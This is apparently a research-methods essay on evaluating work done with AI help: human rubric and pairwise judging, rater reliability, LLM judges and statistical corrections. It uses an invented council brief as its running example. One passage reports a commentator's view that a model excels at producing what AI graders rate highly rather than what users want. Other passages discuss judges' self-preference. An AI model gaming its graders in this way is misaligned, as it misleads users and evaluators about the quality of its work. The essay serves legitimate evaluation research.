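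That result fits the idea that people struggle to use information far from what they already know. But the frontier records what appeared in the chat, which the user may not have read or understood. Ma and colleagues' two designers, for instance, couldn't explain the complete notebooks an agent had produced for them. In the later version of their paper, Lepine and colleagues use measures of incoherence to estimate cognitive load, the demand on a person's working memory, but caution that these are proxies.

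Splitting up a task doesn't necessarily make it checkable, either. Lepine and colleagues' graders rated quality on a five-point scale, so the method replaced one large judgement with many small ones. A researcher could go further by marking some subtasks against an answer key. For the officer's brief, the division might look like this:

| Subtask | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Report how many of South Cambridgeshire's 24 services improved or held steady | Against the published figure of 21 |
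| Calculate the cost of covering one extra day a week at the call centre | Against a worked answer, if every officer gets the same staffing figures |
| Choose which other councils to compare | By judgement |
| Recommend what the council should do | By judgement |

These scores can add up to a high total even when the parts of a brief don't fit together. A valuation might combine a reasonable growth forecast with a reasonable discount rate, the rate used to convert future profits into today's money, even though one assumes a boom and the other a recession. The reconciliation phase in Lepine and colleagues' list should catch some of these conflicts. Still, a simple total over about a hundred subtasks gives the final recommendation roughly 1% of the marks. The researcher can give it more weight, but how much is itself a judgement about what makes a good brief.

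### Free conversations about questions with answers

The third method leaves the conversation open and makes only its end point checkable. For work that mixes research, judgement and drafting, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab recommends "Centaur Evaluations", in which a person and an AI do the task together. The lab argues that the best system for such work may be the one that helps at the right moments, and that testing the AI alone is a poor way to identify it.

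*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much such tests miss. It took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a multiple-choice test widely used to compare AI models. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the chatbot however they wanted. They earned ten cents for each right answer. In half of the design, participants tried each question alone before opening the chatbot, and in the other half they went straight to it. Together with two pilots, the study produced 7,336 conversations.

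Chang and colleagues also put each question to each model 50 times without a user. When the model could reply only with a letter, as in many standard tests, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points across subjects and models. Letting the model answer in its own words reduced the difference to 10 points. Even then, the correlation between the two accuracies on individual questions was only about 0.45. They calculate that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people with the AI had been as accurate as the AI alone on every question.

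The difference between the models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 if they tried the question first. An organisation choosing between a large model and a cheap one could decide differently depending on which comparison it saw.

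Much of the loss came from how people asked their questions. The team looked at over 300 conversations in which a GPT-4o user submitted a wrong answer to a question that the model, working alone, had answered correctly all 50 times. The chatbot gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Often the user had asked a related but vaguer question, such as by leaving out information needed for a maths problem. Only 34% of all conversations followed the pattern assumed in standard tests, where the user passes on the question almost word for word, gets an answer and submits it.

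Both models are now old, so the exact gaps have probably changed. A newer model may be better at asking for the missing information, but a high score on complete questions doesn't show that it is.

Chang and colleagues also trained an AI to imitate the users, which could make such studies much cheaper. On new questions, its results correlated with those of real people at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. But Llama's accuracy without any user already correlated at 0.61, so the simulated users added very little for that model.

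ChatBench is strong evidence that a model's score when tested alone is no substitute for measuring what people achieve with it. It is weaker evidence about open-ended work, because each participant received a complete question and four possible answers, whereas the officer has to work out which questions matter. A researcher could get closer to the officer's task by giving officers a fictional council's budget, staffing and legal duties, and asking which of four pilot schemes satisfies them all. Officers would then have to decide what to ask, and their choice of scheme could still be marked. However, the researcher would have to fix every constraint in advance to ensure that only one scheme works, whereas a real officer can ask whether the budget could be increased.

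### A brief with every fact right

Suppose an invented council employs 500 people and loses only 20 of them a year. Its tenants already wait too long for repairs. Two officers write briefs on the four-day week, and a researcher checks ten facts in each.

The first brief says South Cambridgeshire's trial saved almost £400,000 a year, staff turnover fell by 41%, and 21 of 24 services improved or held steady. All ten of its facts are right. It recommends a four-day week for every department from April, mainly to reduce turnover. But a 41% fall would mean about eight fewer people leaving each year. The brief also doesn't mention that the minister's letter cited falling satisfaction with repairs in South Cambridgeshire. The second brief says the trial lasted 26 months, but it lasted 27. It recommends a six-month pilot in the two departments that struggle to recruit, and leaves repairs out until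 the backlog clears.

The first brief scores 10 out of 10 and the second scores 9, though the second gives much better advice. Planted errors wouldn't reverse the order if the first officer caught them all. Marking the calculations wouldn't reverse it either, because the first officer did none. The researcher could add an item for mentioning the repairs problem, which would help with this council. But somebody has to decide which omissions matter, and this one wouldn't matter at a council with no housing stock.

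Researchers can test how well the checkable part represents the rest by having experts judge the advice in a sample of briefs without seeing the fact-check scores. If the two sets of scores correlated at 0.3, the fact-check would account for only 9% of the variation in the experts' ratings, though it would still be worth reporting as a measure of accuracy. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to assess how competently people use generative AI, similarly recommends keeping skills separate in workplace assessments, because someone with strong knowledge but weak verification habits may need different training from someone who lacks the knowledge.

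## Human judges of the finished work

A housing manager would probably rank the invented council's two briefs in the opposite order to the fact-check. Many researchers therefore have people judge the finished work as a whole. The judges can score it against a rubric, rate it by their own standards, or compare it with another piece of work. They should judge independently and without knowing who had help from an AI.

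### Scoring with a rubric

The researcher chooses criteria for a good brief, such as accurate evidence, a recommendation that follows from it, and attention to the council's circumstances. Each criterion gets a scale and a description of what earns each mark. Raters practise on briefs from outside the study, discuss the marks they disagree about, and then score the study's briefs alone and in random order. The researcher averages the raters' marks and combines the criteria, giving more weight to any that matter more.

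In *Generative AI configurations across creative phases*, Wei and Li (2026) followed most of these steps. They had 120 art and design students recolour a Tang-dynasty ceramic camel with different combinations of text and image AI. Three experts practised on pilot examples, then rated each finished image from 1 to 7 for originality, elaboration, aesthetic quality and cultural accuracy. Wei and Li kept cultural accuracy out of the creativity score, so a beautiful camel in historically impossible colours could still score well for creativity despite a low accuracy rating.

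Whoever writes a rubric has to name the parts of quality in advance. If nobody thought of the repairs backlog when writing the rubric, raters have nowhere to record that a brief ignored it. Raters may also let their overall impression influence their mark on every criterion (the halo effect), in which case eight marks contain little more information than one. But a rubric also gives reasons for a score, which an officer can use to improve.

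Marking with a rubric also takes a lot of time. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of students' research proposals and peer reviews, an instructor needed 20 to 40 minutes to mark one review on 24 criteria. At half an hour per brief, two raters who each marked the same 80 policy briefs would need 80 hours in total.

### Letting experts use their own standards

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed almost the opposite procedure, the consensual assessment technique. The researcher recruits people who know the field and gives them no criteria or training, so any agreement between them can't come from the instructions. Each expert works alone, sees the pieces in a different random order, and rates how creative each piece is compared with the others. Experts usually rate other qualities too, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether the creativity scores measure something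 separate.

*Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* calls the technique a "gold standard" for measuring the creativity of finished products. *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions* used a similar method because definitions of creativity are hard to translate into specific criteria.

The technique assumes that the experts can recognise quality and roughly agree on what it is. It saves the work of writing a rubric but needs a panel of experts, whose time is expensive. *Multimodal creativity assessments following acute and sustained microdosing of lysergic acid diethylamide*, a drug trial, used 16 secondary school art teachers who had taught for an average of 8.4 years. Another drawback is that authors who get a low score don't learn why.

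### Comparing two pieces at a time

In blind pairwise comparison, raters see two pieces of work and choose the better one. Because they don't assign scores, a harsh rater and a generous one can agree. In *Sleep supports the consolidation of newly learned statistical concepts*, ten psychologists with PhDs compared explanations of a statistical term this way. Each judged 118 pairs, and every explanation appeared 20 times in total.

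Researchers usually turn the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each piece of work a score θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

If brief A wins 75% of its comparisons with brief B, the gap between their scores is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. If B also wins 75% of its comparisons with C, the gap between A and C is 2.20, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. With many briefs, a computer finds the scores that make all the observed choices most probable.

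The model assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B for its evidence, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its treatment of costs, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. The scores are also relative, so even the top brief may be poor. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that a preference alone provides no reasons, no feedback and no grade that stays the same when the group of candidates changes.

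In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 40 briefs, that means 400 comparisons. Each comparison uses two briefs, so each brief appears in about 20 comparisons.

### Lawyers try both methods

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubric scoring and pairwise comparison on the same legal work. They had an AI model write documents for 30 tasks at three levels of quality by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in areas such as precision and depth of analysis. Then 51 practising lawyers scored some sets of documents using rubrics written by legal experts and compared others in pairs.

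When choosing between two documents, the lawyers picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put the documents in the intended order only 54.2% of the time, where 50% is chance. The difference looks much larger after pooling all the lawyers' judgements on each task. The average rank correlation with the intended order was then 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. Pooling can produce an almost perfect ranking from individual choices that are wrong a third of the time, if the errors are mostly independent.

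Comparing pairs of documents can take longer overall than scoring each one with a rubric, even though a single comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and a rubric score took 4.73. At those speeds, the 400 comparisons for 40 briefs would take 12.8 hours, while three rubric scores for each brief would take 9.5 hours. The lawyers saw each document in two of their three pairs, so they had often already read one or both documents in a pair. Raters who get new documents each time will be slower.

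The documents meant to be better were also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons after generating new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones. The share who preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps the longer document by L percentage points and the rest of the difference in quality is worth Q, then

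50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the original preference therefore went with length. Some of that may be deserved, since a longer legal document can cover more exceptions, and generating a new version may have changed more than its length. But if officers with a chatbot write longer briefs, raters may prefer their work partly for that reason. Comparing briefs of similar length would show how much of the preference remains.

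### One rater's reliability and a panel's

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work. Here are two raters' marks out of 10 for four briefs:

| Brief | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

Analysis of variance, a standard way of dividing up variation, attributes 2.67 to differences between the briefs, 0.33 to rater 1 being more generous, and 0.67 to everything else. The reliability of one rater is

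2.67 / (2.67 + 0.33 + 0.67) = 0.73

Averaging two raters halves the last two terms, so the reliability of the average is

2.67 / (2.67 + 0.17 + 0.33) = 0.84

More generally, if one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is the Spearman-Brown formula. (Some studies leave out differences in generosity, because they don't affect the ranking. One rater's reliability would then be 0.80.)

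The same ratings can look moderate or excellent depending on which figure a paper emphasises. In *Behavioral differentiation during the AIGC image generation waiting period*, a study of conceptual design, the reliability of originality ratings was 0.674 for one expert and 0.912 for the average of five. Wei and Li use a common guide that calls values from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and those above 0.90 excellent. Both figures are correct, and the second is the relevant one if the study uses the panel's average. But the average of a large panel can be reliable even when the raters agree very weakly. If one rater's reliability is 0.20, the average of 20 raters has a reliability of 0.83.

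A high agreement figure also doesn't show that the raters measured the right thing, because the two raters who went by the number of citations would get a high figure too.

### An experiment with 360 writers

Noy and Zhang (2023) provided an early model for experiments of this kind in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time on average, and evaluators who didn't know who had used AI rated their work 18% higher in quality.

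Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, used a similar design but recorded every exchange with the chatbot. They asked 360 people in Venice, mostly economics students, what they would create if they could create something with their minds alone. The suggested limit was 150 words and 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned 212 participants to have a ChatGPT window, which they could use as they liked, and 148 to work without one. They also varied whether pay depended on a participant's own score, on beating three others, or on a lottery, but this made little difference to the scores.

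Four Italian speakers recruited online rated each text's creativity from 0 to 10. They knew the question and the suggested limits, but not that some writers had access to AI. The average score was 6.11 with access and 5.70 without, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Atzori and colleagues found that the whole gain came from people who used the chatbot. Nearly a quarter of those with access never used it, and they scored about the same as people without access. Scores rose with the number of queries up to about eight and then fell. Access was random, but participants chose whether and how much to use the chatbot, so these patterns may partly reflect differences between the participants.

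The paper's main text doesn't report how closely the four raters agreed. If one rater's reliability were 0.20, the average of four raters' scores would have a reliability of 0.50, and half the variation in those averages would be noise. Random noise makes the difference between the two groups less certain but doesn't bias it. It matters more for individuals, such as those whose pay depended on having the best score in a group of four.

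It is also unclear what the raters in this experiment were rewarding. Texts that shared more wording with the chatbot's replies scored higher, while asking the chatbot for ideas had no clear additional benefit. Atzori and colleagues infer that AI mainly helps people develop and express ideas. But the raters, who were asked about creativity, may have given higher scores to fluent prose. A separate rating for writing quality, as in Amabile's technique, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

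Length may also influence scores. Each extra 100 characters went with a score 0.14 points higher among people without AI and 0.05 points higher among people who had access to it. Atzori and colleagues conclude that length is a weaker sign of quality when people have AI. They may be right, but the difference between the two slopes is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

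### How far experts agree about professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare AI models' work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which. The tasks included legal documents, engineering designs and sales forecasts. A preference for the AI's work counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0. The agreement between two experts was one minus the difference between their scores:

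Agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The experts agreed 70.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked winners at random. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so haste is not an obvious explanation for the disagreement. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from the human's. Experts who compare briefs by two competent officers may well agree less often.

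The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* agreed to a similar extent. Each lawyer's choice between two levels of quality matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents. When they scored with rubrics, reliability was 0.442 for documents that several lawyers had scored.

Experts agree far more when a rubric contains only factual checks. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI on professional tasks, pairs of human raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time on criteria such as computed values, required fields and formatting rules. Agreement this high is a good reason to hand such checks to a program, but it is little evidence that the same experts would agree on a recommendation.

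The same marks can look reliable by one measure of agreement and unreliable by another. *Exposía* reports that pairs of instructors scored 0.787 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, but only 0.198 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Such a gap can arise when most students get the same mark on a criterion, because instructors then agree often without telling strong work from weak. *Exposía* describes the first measure as more informative in that situation, but the low alpha should concern a researcher who wants to know which of two briefs is better. Both figures are averages over individual criteria, and a total across dozens of criteria could be more reliable.

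Relative judgements seem to help most where criteria are vague. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings in pairs than when they scored them one at a time. Agreement improved most for overall impression and least for colour.

### Error, or a real difference in standards?

All of these reliability figures count disagreement between graders as error in measuring one true quality. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in companies, makes this assumption a rule by requiring a company to revise its rubric if Cohen's kappa is below 0.60. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two graders agree on 80% of verdicts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

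A new rubric is sensible if graders have read a vague criterion in different ways. It would be a mistake in the dispute over South Cambridgeshire, where the council's leader and the minister want different things, because it could force them to agree only by deciding whose wishes count. Similarly, in a Thai bar exam described in *SoK*, the grading regulation did not cover a point, and the examiners split over the same answer. The minority's reading was defensible. A clearer regulation would have prevented the split, but it would not have shown that the minority was wrong.

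Collecting more judgements doesn't make such differences disappear either. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed data that included taste tests of coffee, ice cream and pizza. Reliability stayed below 0.8 in all three, even though each product was compared more than 100 times. People like different food, but reliability may also have been lower because each taster made only three to five comparisons.

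Researchers can separate random error from differences in raters' personal standards by having raters score some of the same briefs again a few weeks later. Suppose a typical rater's scores correlate at 0.8 with that rater's own earlier scores but at only 0.4 with another rater's. Then roughly 40% of the variation is shared between raters, another 40% reflects personal standards that stay the same over time, and 20% is random error. The test is imperfect because raters may remember their first scores. It takes little effort, but few experiments on AI-assisted work seem to use it.

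If the judges really do hold different standards, the researcher should find out who holds which. Finance directors might think the chatbot improved the briefs while housing managers think it made them worse. An average over both groups would show no effect. The graders' rubrics can also help explain a split. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with experience of business school grading wrote separate rubrics and often gave the same answer different credit. Comparing their rubrics would show whether they wanted different things or applied the same criteria differently.

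### Inferring the answer from the raters alone

Statisticians have tried to recover a correct answer from raters when nobody has an answer key. The best-known method comes from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. Suppose several raters have marked each of 100 briefs as sound or unsound. The method works as follows:

1. Take the majority's verdict on each brief as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate how often each rater is right by comparing their verdicts with it.
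3. Work out the verdicts again, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the verdicts stop changing.

In the simplest version, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time has 0.41. One very good rater can therefore outvote five mediocre ones. (The full method also allows a rater to be better at recognising sound briefs than unsound ones.)

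*Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (Chai, Sun and Zhang, 2024) explains that such methods don't work for open-ended tasks because they need independent answers, a limited set of possible answers, and one true answer for each task. Briefs meet none of these conditions. Raters' verdicts on the briefs do come from a limited set, but the methods still assume that one verdict is correct and that raters make their mistakes independently.

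Shared bias violates the second assumption. Suppose four of five raters pass every polished brief and fail every plain one, while the fifth checks the reasoning. If polish is unrelated to soundness, the fifth rater will agree with the others about half the time. The method then estimates that this rater is right 50% of the time and assigns a weight of ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, which excludes the only rater who checked the reasoning. Hiring more raters like the other four would increase the method's confidence in its results.

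Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in *Culture as Consensus* (1986), has a more modest aim. Anthropologists use it to find out what a group believes when they don't know the group's answers themselves. For yes-or-no questions, it assumes that two people agree with probability

m = (1 + D₁D₂) / 2

where D is a person's "competence", the probability of knowing the group's answer instead of guessing. Suppose raters A and B agree on 78% of questions, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 71%. Then D_A × D_B = 0.56, D_A × D_C = 0.48 and D_B × D_C = 0.42, and the only solution is 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C. The researcher has worked out how well each rater knows the answers without knowing any of them.

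The theory also includes a check for whether the raters share one set of answers. If finance directors agree among themselves and housing managers do too, but the two groups disagree with each other, one competence score per person won't explain the pattern. The check can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. If all the raters equate polish with soundness, the competence scores measure how well each rater follows that rule. Such scores can help a researcher learn what this group considers a good brief, but not which briefs are sound.

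### Keeping judges blind, competent and awake

Raters may still recognise the source of a piece of work after names are removed. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their experts may have recognised some models by style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A rater who dislikes AI prose, or is impressed by it, could then judge the source rather than the work. Researchers can ask raters to guess the source of each brief after scoring it, and check whether the guesses predict the scores. Rewriting all the briefs in one style would hide the source better, but would also erase any real improvement in the writing.

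Expertise matters most when the faults are hard to see. A general reader can tell whether a brief is clear, but may not notice that the savings it claims depend on a doubtful adjustment for COVID. But experience doesn't make up for a poor judging method. In *JudgmentBench*, pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order better than rubric scores did among both junior and senior lawyers, though the difference was smallest among the most senior.

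Some raters barely look at the criteria. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched people rate chatbot answers. The definitions of the qualities being rated were hidden behind small icons, and most raters struggled to find them. After a redesign made the definitions and the texts easier to see, raters chose the middle of the scale 33 times, down from 59. Five people used each version, so the result is only suggestive, but middling scores can come from confusion as well as from middling work. Asking for a short reason can discourage skimming. For example, Atzori and colleagues had raters supply three keywords for every text.

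Paid raters may now ask a chatbot for the score. This is especially hard to detect because it can raise the usual measures of rating quality. If three raters paste the briefs into the same chatbot, their marks will be close and the intraclass correlation will be high, even though the researcher is unknowingly relying on what is in effect one automated judge. Supervised sessions are the safest protection. For raters who work at home, the researcher can record how long each brief stays open and check whether the marks are closer to a chatbot's than to those of supervised raters.

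### Is expert agreement only a convention?

Even with all these precautions, experts may agree because they learned the same conventions. Officers trained in the same few councils may like the same headings and cautious tone, and none of the statistics above can show whether their agreement comes from shared habits or shared insight.

For some kinds of work, though, meeting the audience's expectations is much of the job. A council commissions a brief to help a committee make a decision. If councillors can follow the argument and use it to answer residents' questions, the brief has largely served its purpose, even if a professor of public policy would dislike its style. The raters should then be councillors, or people who know what councillors need. Similarly, general readers are a reasonable panel for Atzori and colleagues' short creative texts, but a poor one for a company valuation.

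The audience's approval isn't enough to establish a brief's quality, because councillors may like a brief for supporting what they already wanted. Their approval doesn't show that its figures are correct or that it will get tenants' repairs done. The decision also affects tenants, who aren't the brief's intended readers. A researcher can partly allow for these limits by quizzing the councillors on the facts after they have rated the brief. If they gave it 9 out of 10 but now wrongly believe that South Cambridgeshire's tenants were happier with repairs, the 9 measures how persuasive the brief was.

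## Language models as judges of the finished work

An LLM judge is a large language model that a researcher prompts to score or compare pieces of work. It can judge 80 briefs in minutes, using the same instructions for each. But it may favour briefs written with a chatbot, which could lead researchers to find a benefit from using the chatbot that isn't there. Researchers can correct for this bias, but they need people to rate some of the briefs.

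### Setting up a judge

The researcher writes a prompt containing the officers' assignment, the rubric and a description of what earns each mark. In the prompt, the researcher requests a short reason with each score and leaves out which officers had a chatbot. Asking about each criterion in a separate request may reduce the halo effect.

The wording of the prompt can greatly change the results. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B (now an old model) recognised every strong proposal but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the weak proposals but only 74.4% of the strong ones. A judge that passes almost everything can't show whether a chatbot helped, so the researcher should try the prompt on briefs from outside the study and check that the scores spread out.

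Next, the researcher adds a few briefs that people have already scored, as examples. The mix of scores in these examples can bias the judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When the examples were mostly acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one test and 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards rejections did not distort the accuracy in this way. The paper recommends balancing the examples, repeating the scoring with at least four different sets of them, and reporting the average and the spread. It tested only yes-or-no verdicts, so the results may differ for marks from 1 to 5. For the policy briefs, it would also be wise to balance the examples by group, because the judge might favour the chatbot's style if every high-scoring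 example came from an officer with a chatbot.

Adding examples to a rubric doesn't always help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer, and adding examples improved some models' predictions but not others'. The models' written justifications suggested that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, rather than what made a proposal good.

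The same judge may score a brief 3 on one run and 4 on the next, so the researcher runs it several times and averages the scores. As with human raters, averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, so a high intraclass correlation between runs shows only that the judge's scores are repeatable.

The last step is to have people rate a random sample of briefs from each group without seeing the judge's scores. The researcher shouldn't use these briefs as examples or to improve the prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is. It also helps to use the same version of the model for every brief, since an update halfway through would change the judge.

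### Position, length, formatting and self-preference

In a pairwise comparison, the order of the two pieces can affect the verdict. Baig and colleagues found that swapping two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Running both orders and averaging the results cancels a simple preference for whichever piece comes first. But the models with the largest swings also tended to predict researchers' preferences worse, even after averaging, so a large swing is a reason to doubt a judge's averaged verdicts too.

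Length is another documented influence on a model's scores, and *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists it alongside position and the family of the model that wrote the answer. The human lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also favoured padded documents. A researcher can test a judge for length bias by padding some briefs and scoring them again, and for formatting bias by removing headings, bold type and bullet points. If marks drop when the formatting is removed, some of the drop might be fair, since headings help a councillor find the costs.

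Self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own output and often that of related models, is harder to remove. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that the effect persists after researchers account for real differences in quality. This may be because models favour text that seems familiar, or because they treat a certain style as good and therefore both write that way and reward it. In an experiment on policy briefs, either tendency would raise the marks of officers who used the chatbot.

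Choosing a more capable judge does not reliably reduce self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it. Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, found that stronger models were better judges but overestimated their own accuracy. Disguising who wrote a text made judges more accurate, although some kinds of disguise didn't help.

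### A bias that differs between the groups

If a judge scores every brief half a mark too high, the comparison between officers with and without a chatbot is unaffected, because both averages rise by the same amount. Errors that differ between the two groups matter most.

Most of the biases above could easily do so. Officers with a chatbot may write longer briefs with tidier formatting, in a style closer to the judge's own. Position is less of a problem, because the researcher controls the order.

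Ordinary checks of a judge's accuracy can miss a bias in favor of one group. The judge's scores might correlate at 0.9 with human ratings across all the briefs and still average a tenth of a mark too high for that group. That error is small for any single brief, but the chatbot's real effect may be just as small.

Using a judge from a different company than the officers' chatbot should reduce self-preference, but it may not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of one model, but if it is right, briefs written with such a chatbot could get inflated marks from many AI judges.

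*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* offers a general correction for judges that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The correction treats each bias as overconfidence about an identifiable group of answers, such as those from the judge's own model family, and adjusts the predictions afterwards. In tests, this reduced errors for groups the researchers had specified and for groups they hadn't. An experiment that compares two average scores can use a simpler correction.

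### Correcting each group's average

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science*, combines a judge's scores for all the work with human ratings of a sample. For each group,

corrected mean = judge's mean over all the work + mean of (human score − judge's score) in the human-rated sample

Suppose the judge gives an average of 3.2 to officers with a chatbot and 3.0 to officers without one. The human ratings show that it overrates the first group by 0.15 and the second by 0.05:

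| Group | Judge's mean | Human minus judge | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chatbot | 3.20 | −0.15 | 3.05 |
| Without a chatbot | 3.00 | −0.05 | 2.95 |
| Difference | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The judge's bias accounted for half of the apparent benefit, so the researcher has to calculate the correction separately for each group. Subtracting the average error of 0.10 from both means would give 3.10 and 2.90, and the difference would still be 0.20.

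*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves, for yes-or-no verdicts, that the corrected estimate is unbiased whatever the size of either sample. It can still be very imprecise. For numerical scores, the variance of each corrected mean is approximately

Var(judge's score) / n + Var(human score − judge's score) / m

where n is the number of briefs the judge scores and m is the number that people rate. Say there are 400 briefs in each group and people rate 50 of them. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the human-minus-judge differences have one of 0.5, the variance is

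0.36/400 + 0.25/50 = 0.0009 + 0.0050 = 0.0059

The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then √(2 × 0.0059), or about 0.11, so a corrected benefit of 0.10 could easily be chance. The judge's uncorrected scores would have given a difference of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04, which looks like overwhelming evidence.

About 85% of the remaining variance comes from the human-rated sample, so scoring thousands more briefs with the judge would barely reduce the standard error, but doubling the human ratings to 100 per group would reduce it to 0.08. The judge's scores still help, because the 50 human ratings per group would give a standard error of 0.14 on their own if human scores have a standard deviation of 0.7.

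A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

corrected mean = λ × judge's mean over all the work + mean of (human score − λ × judge's score) in the human-rated sample

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves only the human average. The method estimates λ from the data, so a judge whose scores are mostly noise gets a weight near 0. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that with large samples, choosing λ this way makes the result at least as good as using the human ratings alone.

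The guarantee doesn't extend to very small samples. The paper cites work by Eyre and Madras in which prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than ordinary statistics with very few human ratings. Its software, evalstats, therefore requires at least 15 human ratings. That is a bare minimum, since 15 per group in the example above would give a standard error of 0.19, nearly twice the effect.

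The paper also tested how often the correction finds a difference when none exists, using about 3.68 million simulated trials across nine statistical tests. The trials varied the judge's bias, the judge's noise and the sample sizes. False positives stayed at the intended rate even when several biases were present at once.

### What the correction assumes

People must rate a random sample from each group. If they rate only the briefs with surprising scores, the judge's average error in that sample will differ from its average error in the rest. The judge's model and prompt must be the same for the sample as for everything else. The human raters must use the judge's scale and must not know which officers had a chatbot.

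The largest assumption is that the human ratings are valid. Prediction-powered inference estimates the average score that the human raters would have given if they had read everything. If fluent prose sways the raters too, and they overrate the chatbot group by 0.10, the corrected difference of 0.10 is due entirely to fluency. A rater who secretly asks a chatbot for the scores does even more damage, because the ratings that are supposed to remove the judge's bias then contain it.

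### Hard judgements about open-ended work

*TASTE* is a demanding test of whether models can stand in for experts. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 AI safety research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field took part, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

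The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. That researcher's preference is the label. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The lowest score was about 41%, but with only 92 pairs, that doesn't necessarily mean the model tends to prefer the proposals researchers scored lower.

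Baig and colleagues put human agreement at 77%. Many pairs had no other researcher who had scored both proposals, so for each proposal they drew a score from someone who hadn't discussed it with the researcher behind the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. A more usual measure, which uses pairs where one other researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

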